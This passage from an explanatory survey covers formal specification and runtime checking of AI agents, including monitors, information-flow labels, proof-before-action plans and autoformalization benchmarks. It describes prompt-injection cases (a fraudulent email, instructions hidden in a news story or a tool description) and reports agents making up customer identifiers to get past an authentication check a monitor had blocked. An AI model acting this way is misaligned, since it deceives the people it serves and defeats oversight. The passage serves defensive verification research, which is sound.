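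Later systems go beyond fixed responses. Agent-C translates rules about sequences of actions into logic and uses an SMT solver while the language model is writing a tool call, so the model can only produce a call that follows the rules. ProbGuard learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation, and warns before one happens. The table's figures for both systems come from the survey by Dantas and colleagues. The AgentSpec row covers its tests on household robots.

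| System | Tasks | Effect on violations | Effect on useful work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household-robot tasks with ten kinds of hazard | Completed hazardous tasks fell from 0–79%, depending on the hazard, to 0% | Completed safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 millisecond per check |
| Agent-C | Retail and airline customer service | Compliance rose to 100%, from 83.7% with GPT-5 and 77.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With GPT-5, task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6% | Not quantified |
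| ProbGuard | Household-agent tasks | Unsafe behaviour fell by 65% | The agent completed 80.4% of tasks | Not quantified |

Agent-C's gain in task success probably comes from replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one, where a simpler monitor would only block it. But a score of 100% means that the agent obeyed the rules in the test, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for such scores as very low. In the customer-service study where a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, few tasks ended both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to the agents making up customer identifiers to get past the authentication check when the monitor blocked the legitimate route. None of the seven systems in the survey fully checks whether an identifier is genuine.

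### Information-flow labels

Neither kind of rule above depends on where a piece of data came from. Suppose a fraudulent email gives a new account number for the water company. The agent puts the number into a request for approval, the account holder approves it, and the payment passes every check.

An information-flow label records the origin or sensitivity of data, and anything a program computes from the data inherits the label. A designer could label email text "untrusted" and the account holder's saved list of payees "trusted", and then require every payment's recipient to be trusted. A value computed from both counts as untrusted, so a new account number taken from an email fails the check. A "secret" label on the account balance would similarly keep it out of messages to companies. The programming language that Garby, Gordon and Sands designed for agents tracks data this way.

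Language models make labels hard to use, because any part of the output may depend on anything the model has read. After the model reads one untrusted email, the tracking program has to label everything the model writes as untrusted, including a correct payment to the water company. To avoid this, the designer can keep the model away from the raw data, or have ordinary code choose the recipient from the trusted list.

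Labels also don't describe what a text means. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) imagine an assistant at a financial firm that drafts emails to clients from news stories. An attacker hides an instruction in a story, and the draft tells the client to wire money to the attacker. They propose a rule that news may inform a summary but may not produce content that recommends an action. A label can show that a sentence came from the news feed, but a person or program still has to judge whether the sentence recommends an action.

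### Proof before action

A monitor that checks one call at a time may act too late, after earlier calls have done part of the damage. In *Guardians of the Agents* (ACM Queue, 2025), Meijer proposes that an agent write out its plan and supply a proof that the plan is safe before any of it runs.

The analogy is with bytecode verification. Java and .NET programs are distributed as bytecode, a list of simple instructions that may come from an untrusted source. Before running them, the platform checks that they can't corrupt memory, mix up data types or bypass access controls, so the user doesn't have to trust the programmer or the compiler. Meijer wants the same for AI. Producing a safe plan may be difficult, but checking one should be simple and require no trust in the model.

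In the article's main example, a user asks an agent to fetch and summarize some emails. The model writes a plan to fetch the emails, summarize them, and return the summary. It hasn't read the emails yet, so the plan refers to them only by a variable name. If an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, that instruction can't add a step because the plan is already written. It could still distort the summary, since a language model writes that too.

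The plan itself could be malicious if a tool's description, which the model reads before planning, contained an attacker's instruction. A policy therefore names the fetched emails as a source and the body of any message to an address outside the company as a sink. A program-analysis tool such as CodeQL then searches the plan for a path from the source to the sink, and the plan runs only if there is none. Here the agent supplies only the plan, and the analysis tool proves that it complies with the policy, as in bytecode verification.

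A second example shows how easily such a specification can be too weak. A user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the specification requires only that both files be gone afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. The article attaches this condition to the deletion tool, which must leave alone any file that doesn't match the pattern it receives. The specification for the whole task also needs a frame condition protecting the other files, because a plan that calls the tool with "*.txt" meets the tool's condition and still deletes every text file.

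The analogy with bytecode is weakest here. Java's designers had to specify only once the few properties that the platform checks in every program, whereas somebody has to write a policy for each set of tools an agent uses, and sometimes for each task. Meijer also expects some checks to remain at run time, just as Java checks array bounds while a program runs.

The method also needs the plan in advance, but according to Dantas and colleagues, most agents in realistic use choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Fixed workflows can be checked quickly. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, a tool that analyses agent workflows before they run, handles up to 5,000 steps in under a second. Of 18 workflows tested, 55% failed a policy about human approval. Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning in advance affects the quality of an agent's answers.

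### When a predicate needs judgement

All of these languages build rules from atomic predicates, and a formula is only as exact as its predicates. A checker can read "the amount is 40" directly from the call and "approved" from a log. "The recipient is a family member" requires a list that somebody keeps up to date. "The command is destructive" requires an analysis of code that may be written to look harmless. A person or a model has to judge whether something is "harmful" or "misleading".

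AgentSpec's experiments include some predicates in the middle of this range. To stop a robot from pouring water onto a laptop, Wang and colleagues used a list of objects that may safely get wet. When they asked OpenAI's o1 model to write a rule against unsafe pouring, the rule banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Another rule it wrote did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as dangerous.

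In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model, called the labeller, to decide which atomic predicates are true at each step of a run. A separate monitor then updates a temporal-logic formula so that it states what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For the rule "no payment p until the account holder approves p", the formula becomes true once the labeller records the approval and false if it records the payment first. Any other event leaves it unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labeller is perfect, a verdict of "violated" means that no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule.

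The method was tested on agents in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking, and school science experiments. The rules concerned order and repetition, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. The table shows how often two of the labelling models judged individual predicates correctly.

| Labelling model | Trucks | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, a small open model | 77% | 87% | 98% |
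| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

The method found violations more reliably than large models that read the whole log and judged it directly, even when it used small models for labelling. Giving those judges the correct labels did not reliably help, so at least part of their difficulty was in reasoning about time. In a separate test on artificial logs, smaller models began to fail when two related events were about ten steps apart. Large models handled simple formulas but also got worse on complicated ones. The judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

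The comparison also favours the monitor because Alamdari and colleagues computed the correct answers by running the same monitor with perfect labels. Only labelling errors could lower its score, and predicates such as "package 2 is on the truck" are much easier to judge than "this message is misleading".

Labelling errors weaken the monitor's guarantee. Suppose an agent sends 50 messages, the rule is never to send a misleading one, and the labeller is wrong about each message with probability ε. The monitor guarantees only that the *labelled* run follows the rule. The real run can break the rule only if at least one label is wrong, which has probability at most 50ε, whether or not the errors are independent. With ε = 0.0002, or one error in 5,000, the bound is 1%. With ε = 0.02, roughly the error rate in the science setting, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. At that rate, if the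 errors are independent, the chance that all 50 labels are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Some labelling errors do more harm than others. Wrongly labelling a harmless message "misleading" only blocks it, while failing to label a misleading message lets it through. For "approved", wrongly applying the label is the worse error because it releases money. A designer therefore needs both error rates, not just a single accuracy figure. Error rates measured on ordinary messages are also a poor guide to how the labeller will perform against an attacker, who can keep rewording a message until the labeller misses it. If each wording had an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 87%.

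Commercial systems now mix the two kinds of predicate. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces that its policy product can also check tool inputs and outputs for prompt injection and exposure of sensitive data. The Lean proofs about Cedar cover how the policies combine into a decision, but not whether a detector has recognized an attack.

### Natural-language constitutions

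A constitution, in this sense, is a list of ordinary-language principles that developers use to train a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model learns from feedback based on such principles. Dantas and colleagues count 58 principles in that constitution and note that it has no formal semantics. Principles may conflict, and nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them.

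The two approaches fail in different situations. Suppose a fraudster poses as the account holder's landlord, and the account holder approves the payment. The Cedar policies allow the payment because it matches the approval. A model trained to be honest and to care about the user might point out that the message looks suspicious, even without a rule for this case. But no principle about honesty guarantees that the agent will never pay 400 pounds on an approval for 40, whereas the Cedar policies do if the payment records are right and every order goes through the check.

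Kumar and Jha say constitutions have the practical advantage that people without specialist training can write them. They object that two teams can't reliably combine their constitutions, that the same word may mean different things in each, and that after training there is no separate specification to audit or update. The last objection needs qualifying, because a company can publish its constitution and keep every version. However, changing the text does not change a model that has already been trained, whereas a new Cedar policy applies from the next request.

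Kumar and Jha also argue that Cedar's policies don't naturally express when a model should refuse a request or what its outputs may contain. They recommend combining Cedar with other languages instead of replacing it. For the payment agent, Cedar could control the payments while the constitution guides what the agent writes to the account holder. The approval depends on both, because the account holder reads the agent's description of the bill before deciding. If that description is misleading, the log will still show a valid approval.

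## Turning an informal requirement into a formal one

The payment property φ began as the English sentence "Do not pay anyone unless the account holder has approved." An engineer turns such a sentence into a formula in five steps: collect the requirements, fix the vocabulary, choose one reading of each requirement, write the formula, and test it. The engineer often returns to an earlier step when testing gives an unexpected result.

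The payment agent's requirements might come from the account holder, the bank's terms and a record of past mistakes. Fixing the vocabulary means deciding which events and atomic predicates the formulas can use. The event approve(p, r, a), for example, records the payment, the recipient and the amount but not the person who approved, so no formula built from it can restrict who may approve.

### Three readings of one rule

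Suppose that Ana set up the agent and shares the account with Ben. The English rule leaves at least three questions open. Does an approval cover only the stated amount? Does it lapse? Does Ben count as "the account holder"? With two possible answers to each, there are eight readings. Here are three of them, each strict about one question only:

- **Amount reading:** the agent may pay only the amount approved. Either holder may approve, and approvals never lapse.
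- **Expiry reading:** the agent must pay within 30 days of the approval. Either holder may approve, and the amount may change.
- **Holder reading:** only Ana may approve. The amount may change, and approvals never lapse.

One trace separates them, once the events also record the day and the approver:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | approve(Ana, 1, water company, 40) |
| 2 | approve(Ben, 2, gas company, 60) |
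| 3 | pay(2, gas company, 60) |
| 4 | pay(1, water company, 45) |

The trace violates the holder reading on day 3 and the amount reading on day 4, but satisfies the expiry reading throughout. Ana doesn't need to read a formula to say which of these payments she objects to. Showing her a second trace with a late payment would settle whether approvals lapse.

Suppose she wants exact amounts and a 30-day limit, and is happy for Ben to approve. The earlier formula for φ has no time limit, so the engineer writes a new one:

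G(pay(p) → O[0,30] approve(p))

The operator O, "once", refers to the past. The formula requires that whenever the agent makes payment p, Ana or Ben has approved p, with the same recipient and amount, within the previous 30 days.

Ana's answers were not in the original sentence. Tools that treat formalization as translation rely on the sentence already containing everything the formula needs. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, summarizes a 2025 seminar at which Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed questioned whether it does. Castillo-Effen had given people and AI agents the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. In the preliminary results, the agents produced well-formed specifications but fixed details too early and let the meanings of terms drift. The people kept reformulating the problem until its terms were stable, and only then formalized it.

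### Structured English and patterns

An engineer can leave less room for ambiguity by restricting the English. NASA's tool FRET accepts requirements made up of fixed fields: a scope, a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. For example:

Upon stop, the agent shall within 5 seconds satisfy halted.

The condition is "upon stop", the component is "the agent", the timing is "within 5 seconds" and the response is "satisfy halted". There is no scope, so the requirement applies to the whole run. FRET turns the fields into temporal logic by fixed rules, so two engineers who fill them in the same way get the same formula.

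Somebody still has to translate the original sentence into restricted English. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose a tool called REACT that uses a language model for this. Their example is a requirement for a NASA rover: once it is navigating a path, it shall continue to move and complete the segment by reaching a traffic cone. This leaves unclear, for example, whether a rover that leaves the path before reaching the cone has broken the rule. The model writes several restricted-English versions, one for each interpretation. REACT then shows the user traces on which the versions disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each trace. FRET turns the remaining version into a formula. Mavridou and colleagues present this as a research idea with a worked example, and don't measure how often users end up with the version they meant.

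A property pattern is a ready-made formula with blanks. The precedence pattern, "b does not happen before a", is ¬b W a, which fits the original payment rule. The response pattern, "every a leads to a later b", is G(a → F b), which fits the stop order. The engineer chooses a pattern by its English description, which avoids slips such as writing U for W. In temporal logic sketching, a related method, the engineer leaves the difficult parts of a formula blank and supplies good and bad example traces. An algorithm then fills in the blanks so that the formula fits the traces.

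Neither method helps an engineer who can't tell whether the result is right. At the seminar, Shahar Maoz pointed out that very little research has examined how well engineers learn and use patterns. Maoz had also tested how easily 181 participants understood Boolean formulas. Removing negation signs and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. The new payment formula has no negation sign, unlike ¬pay(p) W approve(p), but the experiment didn't test temporal operators.

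### How well AI models translate requirements

Autoformalization is the use of an AI model to translate ordinary language into a formal language. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, tried it on descriptions of three scenarios in which robots work with people: delivering coffee, carrying things with a user as guide, and working on a factory line. They first did the work by hand, listing 71 requirements, marking 52 of them as checkable in their formal model, and writing 72 queries to check those. Each query asks for the probability that something happens within a time limit. They then gave the work to Gemini 3.1 Pro in three stages.

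| Stage | The model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | List the requirements in a description | Of the 55 it listed, 24 matched a hand-written requirement, 21 matched partly and 10 did not match; it missed 28 of the 71 |
| Filtering | Decide which requirements the formal model can express | It kept 49 of the 52 checkable requirements, and also 5 of the 19 others |
| Translation | Write the formal queries | Of 72 queries, 69 compiled and 25 were identical to the hand-written ones; a judge accepted 31 more |

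The omissions in the first stage are the most worrying result. The model often left out conditions such as detecting failures or guaranteeing that a task finishes. In the guided-transport scenario it missed 15 of 26 requirements, including those about battery charge and human fatigue. A missing requirement causes no error later, because it has no query that could fail to compile. The model also added plausible requirements that were not in the text, such as a safe following distance.

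A language model acted as judge in the first and third stages. In the third, it raised the share of queries counted as correct from 34.7% to 77.8%. Some of this increase is clearly legitimate, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A". Judging other cases requires knowledge of the model of the robot, for example that the robot is at its destination exactly when its "navigate" action is complete. But most of the increase came from the factory queries, where the judge accepted all 25 that compiled and differed from the hand-written ones. It was also instructed to tolerate small differences in time limits. That may be harmless in a simulated coffee delivery, but requiring an agent to halt within five seconds is different from requiring it to halt within six.

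Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each stage on hand-made input, so they have no figure for the whole pipeline. If the losses at each stage were independent, about 44% of the requirements would become correct queries (43/71 × 49/52 × 56/72), even counting partial matches as found.

Another benchmark, *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), uses tests instead of a judge. AI agents had to specify which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid example and rejected every invalid one. Many of the invalid examples came from contestants who had built inputs to break each other's programs. In one illustration, the task is to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1, but a specification that requires only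 that the number at the chosen position be 20 would also accept 3.

The best model, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of the problems, coincidentally the same figure as in the robot study. GPT-5.3 Codex passed on 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% on the valid examples alone, so many of its specifications were too permissive and could let faulty programs through. Of the 187 problems for which it wrote a wrong specification, it still solved 153 in Python. When it judged its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

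Newer models do much better, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. With GPT-5.2 as judge, 83% of translations passed for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own single attempts. A further review of 54 rejections found real translation errors in only 4 and attributed the rest to the judge. The review was not fully independent, because the reviewers were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 itself, although Zhang and colleagues had validated the review process against human labels for other systems. Lean's library also provides a large shared vocabulary for mathematical statements, but there is no such library for describing a coffee robot.

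### Testing a specification before proving anything

An engineer can look for mistakes in a formula, whoever wrote it, before anyone attempts a proof. This checking can be a large part of the work. Pamela Zave told the 2025 seminar that 62% of the code in her formal model of network architecture is there only to validate the model.

The simplest check is whether the formula accepts example traces that the requirement's author has already judged good and rejects those judged bad. The new payment formula still allows the agent to pay the water bill twice on one approval, so it fails this test if Ana has marked such a trace as bad. For programs, *VerusEval* (2026) counts a specification's rejection of a wrong output only if the specification accepts the corresponding input. Otherwise, a specification that excluded every input would score well on rejecting wrong outputs.

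A vacuity check looks for formulas that hold only because their conditions never arise. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI model had to formalize a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. An engineer can catch this by using a solver to check whether any value of x satisfies the condition alone.

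Mutation means breaking the system on purpose to see whether the proof against its specification fails. If an engineer deletes the amount check from the payment program and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover amounts. But mutation finds only the gaps exposed by the changes the engineer tries.

Translating a formula back into English lets the person who wrote the requirement check it without learning logic. Fixed rules are safer for this than a language model, which may give the formula's intended meaning instead of its actual one, especially if the original requirement is still in its context. A rule-based translation of EF(reply) would read "on at least one possible future, a reply eventually comes", and someone who wrote "it is always possible to reach a reply" would have a chance to notice the difference.

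Finally, a second person or model can formalize the same requirement independently, and a solver can search for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. The author then decides which formula treats that trace correctly. Even if the solver proves the formulas equivalent, both may contain the same mistake, and this is more likely if the same model wrote them. A working group at the seminar therefore recommended using different models, and warned of bias when one model writes both the code and the specification.

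The bias can arise even when people wrote the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a requirement and a C program that didn't meet it, without saying that the program was wrong. Only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs received a specification that the researchers' tests classed as faithful. The true share may be higher, because many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex for the tests to classify. In 33 cases, GPT-5.5's specification let the verifier approve the faulty program. Six of these specifications were too weak, and the other 27 had copied the program's mistake. A successful proof is misleading in such a case, so it helps if at least one of the two versions comes from somebody who has not seen the code.

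Opinions differ on whether a language model should do any of this checking. Chechik and colleagues report that the working group strongly rejected using language models for verification and wanted them to generate and explain specifications instead. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, similarly treat the models as assistants whose specifications need checks on syntax, types, consistency, links to the original requirements, and agreement with how the system behaves. The measurements give this caution some support, since GPT-5.3 Codex missed a quarter of its own errors and GPT-5.2 rejected many correct translations by its successors. A model judge can still flag suspicious cases for a person to read.

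### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no AI, however capable, can fully solve the problem. They were responding to OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered the announcement in September 2026 and noted that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean.

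Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In the first, the AI is given a faithful Lean translation of a theorem's statement and has to prove it in Lean, using the prose proof as a guide. Any proof that Lean accepts counts as success. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, statements and arguments, and preserve the meaning of each.

Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but not that the prose proof is right. In one of their examples, a user gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1 that relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT corrected the roots and returned a correct Lean proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the prose bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less.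 They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong, only that the Lean proof doesn't show it is right.

Their impossibility argument concerns the second task. It has five premises:

1. A trustworthy translator always gives an output, which is either a faithful translation that Lean accepts or a report that the text has none.
2. A text that refers to a number that does not exist has no faithful translation.
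3. An author can define a number whose existence is hard to settle. Take a numbered list of all polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ with whole-number coefficients. For some position e in the list, let nₑ be the smallest n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and let rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1). The author then remarks that, obviously, (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but rₑ exists only if nₑ does.
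4. If k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether nₑ exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem, meaning a device that always knows whether a given program will stop. For any program, some polynomial in the list has a solution for exactly those n on which the program halts. For that polynomial, nₑ exists only if the program runs forever on some input. The oracle could test the inputs one by one, but if the program halts on all of them, the search never ends.
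5. More complicated definitions of the same kind make the question harder without limit. The measure of difficulty is the number of successive limits that a computation needs. The halting problem needs one, and for every number l from 2 upwards, some version of the definition needs exactly l.

The translator in premise 1 would therefore have to solve a problem that no finite number of limits can solve. Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem" in this sense.

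An AI that keeps trying until Lean accepts its translation may still end up with an unfaithful one. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n is zero whenever x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so it has a solution for every n, and nₑ does not exist. However, Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1, and Lean accepts the equation.

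Premises 3 to 5 are proved mathematically, so the argument depends on the first two. The second is open to doubt, because a person could translate the passage into French without knowing whether nₑ exists, and a Lean translator could similarly write "if nₑ exists, then …" and leave its existence for somebody to prove. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably reply that this claim is weaker than the author's, and that by their definition a translation is not faithful if it asserts something different. But then the hard part is finding out whether the author was entitled to make the claim, rather than understanding it.

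The first premise is stronger than most users need. The theorem does not apply to a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy translator will have to give that answer in many cases. The theorem includes no estimate of how often real texts raise such questions. Program verification has a similar limit, since no algorithm can verify every program, but people have still verified a compiler and an operating-system kernel.

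Their practical examples are more worrying, and the failures have ordinary causes. In 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. For one book, Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, but a Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. Other AIs had done most of the checking of whether the translations matched the originals.

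Unlike textbooks, requirements for AI systems usually come with no prose proof that the formal proof must match. If the payment program provably satisfies the right formula, it doesn't matter whether the proof resembles anyone's original reasoning, so the complaint about OpenAI's proof does not apply. But the first task starts from a statement assumed to be faithful, and with requirements, writing a faithful statement is the whole difficulty. Formalizing a requirement is therefore like the second task without the proofs.

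Second, the translator can often ask the author. "The account holder" presupposes that there is exactly one, just as "the smallest n" presupposes that there is at least one. A careless programmer might handle a joint account by taking the first name on it, which is a silent default like Lean's zero. A careful translator would ask Ana whether Ben counts. Her answer would settle the matter because the decision is hers, whereas the textbook's author could not make nₑ exist by answering a question. So the impossibility result does not prevent a translator from resolving ambiguities that the author can settle.

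Asking people what they meant has limits. Ben may disagree with Ana and insist that both of them approve large payments. The people who wrote a law or an industry standard may be out of reach, or may have chosen a vague word because they couldn't agree on a precise one. The translator also has to think of the question. If nobody asks what should happen when Ana dies, the formula still permits the agent to keep paying, for up to 30 days, the bills she approved, although nobody decided that it should.

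## Hand-written formal semantics

The payment formula refers to events such as pay(p), but the payment agent's code consists of instructions in a programming language. To prove anything about the code, an engineer needs to know exactly what those instructions do. A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what every program or instruction in a language does. Researchers have traditionally written these definitions by hand, and the definition of a popular language can be as long as a book.

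### Three rules and one run

An operational semantics defines a language through rules for single steps of execution. Let ⟨c, s⟩ be a situation in which c is the part of the program left to run and s lists the current value of every variable. A toy language with only assignments and loops needs three rules. In each rule, "rest" is the code after the current statement, which may be empty.

| Rule | Condition | Step |
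|---|---|---|
| Assign | none | ⟨x := e; rest, s⟩ → ⟨rest, s with x set to the value of e⟩ |
| Repeat | b is true in s | ⟨while b {d}; rest, s⟩ → ⟨d; while b {d}; rest, s⟩ |
| Exit | b is false in s | ⟨while b {d}; rest, s⟩ → ⟨rest, s⟩ |

This program pays 40-pound instalments for as long as the balance covers them, then records that it has finished:

while balance ≥ 40 {balance := balance − 40}; done := 1

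With LOOP short for the whole "while" command, a run from a balance of 100 pounds takes six steps:

| Step | Rule | Program still to run | balance | done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | LOOP; done := 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | Repeat | balance := balance − 40; LOOP; done := 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | Assign | LOOP; done := 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | Repeat | balance := balance − 40; LOOP; done := 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | Assign | LOOP; done := 1 | 20 | 0 |
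| 5 | Exit | done := 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | Assign | nothing | 20 | 1 |

Running the program would give the same answer, but the rules also let us prove things about every starting balance at once. Each pass through the loop subtracts 40, and a pass begins only if the balance is at least 40. The balance therefore never becomes negative, and the loop must end. If the balance starts at n pounds, it always ends as the remainder of n divided by 40.

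### Semantics for real languages and machines

Real languages need many more rules, such as those for memory, function calls and errors. Michael Norrish formalized a large part of C in his 1998 doctoral thesis. Chucky Ellison and Grigore Roşu published a more complete semantics of C in 2012. They used K, a framework that turns a set of rules into an interpreter, so they could run C programs on the semantics. The interpreter behaved correctly on 99.2% of 776 test programs from the developers of the GCC compiler.

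The Ethereum virtual machine, which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain, is much smaller than C. Every computer on the network must get the same result from each program, so its developers already shared a large set of tests. In 2018, Everett Hildenbrandt and colleagues published a semantics for it, also written in K, that passed all 40,683 official tests.

For processors, the rules describe machine instructions. The body that maintains RISC-V, an open instruction set, has adopted a formal model of it written in Sail, a language for describing processors. The model is complete enough to boot Linux, but it still had a bug, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) found when they verified a small operating-system kernel against it in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They also found a bug in the tool that translates Sail into Lean.

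Python is harder to formalize because it has no official formal definition to match. Parenthetically Speaking's *Programming Languages as Objects in Nature*, an essay by a researcher who helped write a semantics for Python, contrasts it with Standard ML, whose designers defined it mathematically. If an implementation of Standard ML disagrees with the definition, its developer has to fix the implementation, whereas the developer of a language like Python can dismiss the definition. The essay compares such languages to natural objects, which researchers can only poke and measure. It proposes a "tested semantics", in which researchers write rules, run them on many programs, and compare the results with those of the real implementation.

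Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, applied a similar method with AI agents. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 copied its functions line by line into Lean. One function calculates how many numbers a Python range contains, and its copy has to reproduce the way C's unsigned numbers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a separate agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, or about 16% of CPython. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

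The comparison with real Python is essential because an AI model can write a plausible description of the wrong program. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the part of etcd, a widely used database, that keeps copies of the data consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator built from a defined semantics, because a correction to one of its rules applies to every program it translates.

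### Undefined behaviour

A semantics also has to cover programs that do something senseless, such as reading the 101st item of a list of 100. A rule could stop the program with an error or return a default value such as zero. C leaves the result undefined, so the C standard places no requirement on what happens after such a read, and a compiler may assume that one never occurs. This makes programs faster, because the compiler doesn't have to add a check to every read.

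Suppose the payment agent stores 100 approved amounts, numbered from 0 to 99, and handles payment i like this:

```
a = approved[i];
if (i >= 100) return;
if (a == amount) pay();
```

A team proves this code correct with a semantics in which reading past the end of the list gives zero. For i = 100, a becomes zero, the second line ends the function, and the agent pays nothing. Another team has proved its compiler correct with the standard C semantics, in which that read is undefined. The compiler may therefore assume that i is below 100 and delete the second line as having no effect. If it does, the compiled program reads whatever is in memory after the list, and if that value equals the requested amount, the program makes a payment that nobody approved. Both proofs are valid, but they use different definitions of C.

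### Chlipala's end-to-end argument

In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that an extra layer need not add another specification that has to be trusted. He proposes proving all the layers together, which removes the intermediate specifications from the trusted base.

Let L be the semantics of the programming language and M the semantics of the machine instructions. The proof has three parts:

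1. Every run of the payment program under L satisfies φ and contains no undefined behaviour.
2. If a program has no undefined behaviour under L, every run of its compiled version under M matches a run that L allows.
3. Every run of the processor on any machine program matches a run that M allows.

Together these show that every run of the processor on the compiled payment program satisfies φ. L and M do not appear in this conclusion, so someone can rely on it without reading them.

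A serious mistake in L would make one of the parts unprovable. If L made out-of-range reads return zero, the proof about the compiler would fail, because the compiler deletes checks that matter under that rule. If L made such reads undefined, the proof about the payment program would fail, because the program reads the list before checking i. If the two teams used different versions of L, the proof assistant would reject the combination of their parts.

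Some mistakes could survive. For example, L and the compiler might both give the same wrong answer when dividing negative numbers. The compiled program would then behave as L describes, so the proof of φ would still hold, even though a C programmer would expect a different answer.

Chlipala's group has built two small examples. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) verifies an internet-controlled lightbulb. A single proof covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor. The system runs on a reconfigurable chip in place of a custom-made one.

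*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verifies a garage-door opener that opens the door only for the holder of a secret key. Different parts of the software use different programming languages and verification methods, but the final theorem depends only on the semantics of machine language. The trusted base therefore includes the processor but no compiler, because the project verifies only the software.

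The argument holds only if the top specification, the bottom specification and the proof checker are all correct. The proofs also need to be in one proof system, since otherwise somebody has to write L twice and the versions may differ. The result covers only what the top specification describes, so if that specification leaves out timing, the middle layers may still leak a secret through delays.

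Chlipala adds that the systems verified so far assume perfect knowledge of the layer beneath them, while AI agents will have to cope with uncertainty and possibly hostile platforms. Chlipala still thinks the lesson may extend to self-improving AI systems, because people could check the overall specification without inspecting every internal change. That would help greatly, but it requires having such a specification. The garage door's specification is short because "the owner" can be defined as whoever holds the key, but requirements about harm or deception have no comparably simple definition.

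Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the same approach on a larger scale to verify the xv6 kernel, a teaching version of Unix with 6,657 lines of code that was not designed with verification in mind. Their main theorem covers only console input and output and when the power goes on or off. For instance, if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. For this to hold, the kernel must correctly manage memory, switch between processes and recover from power failures, on up to eight processor cores at once.

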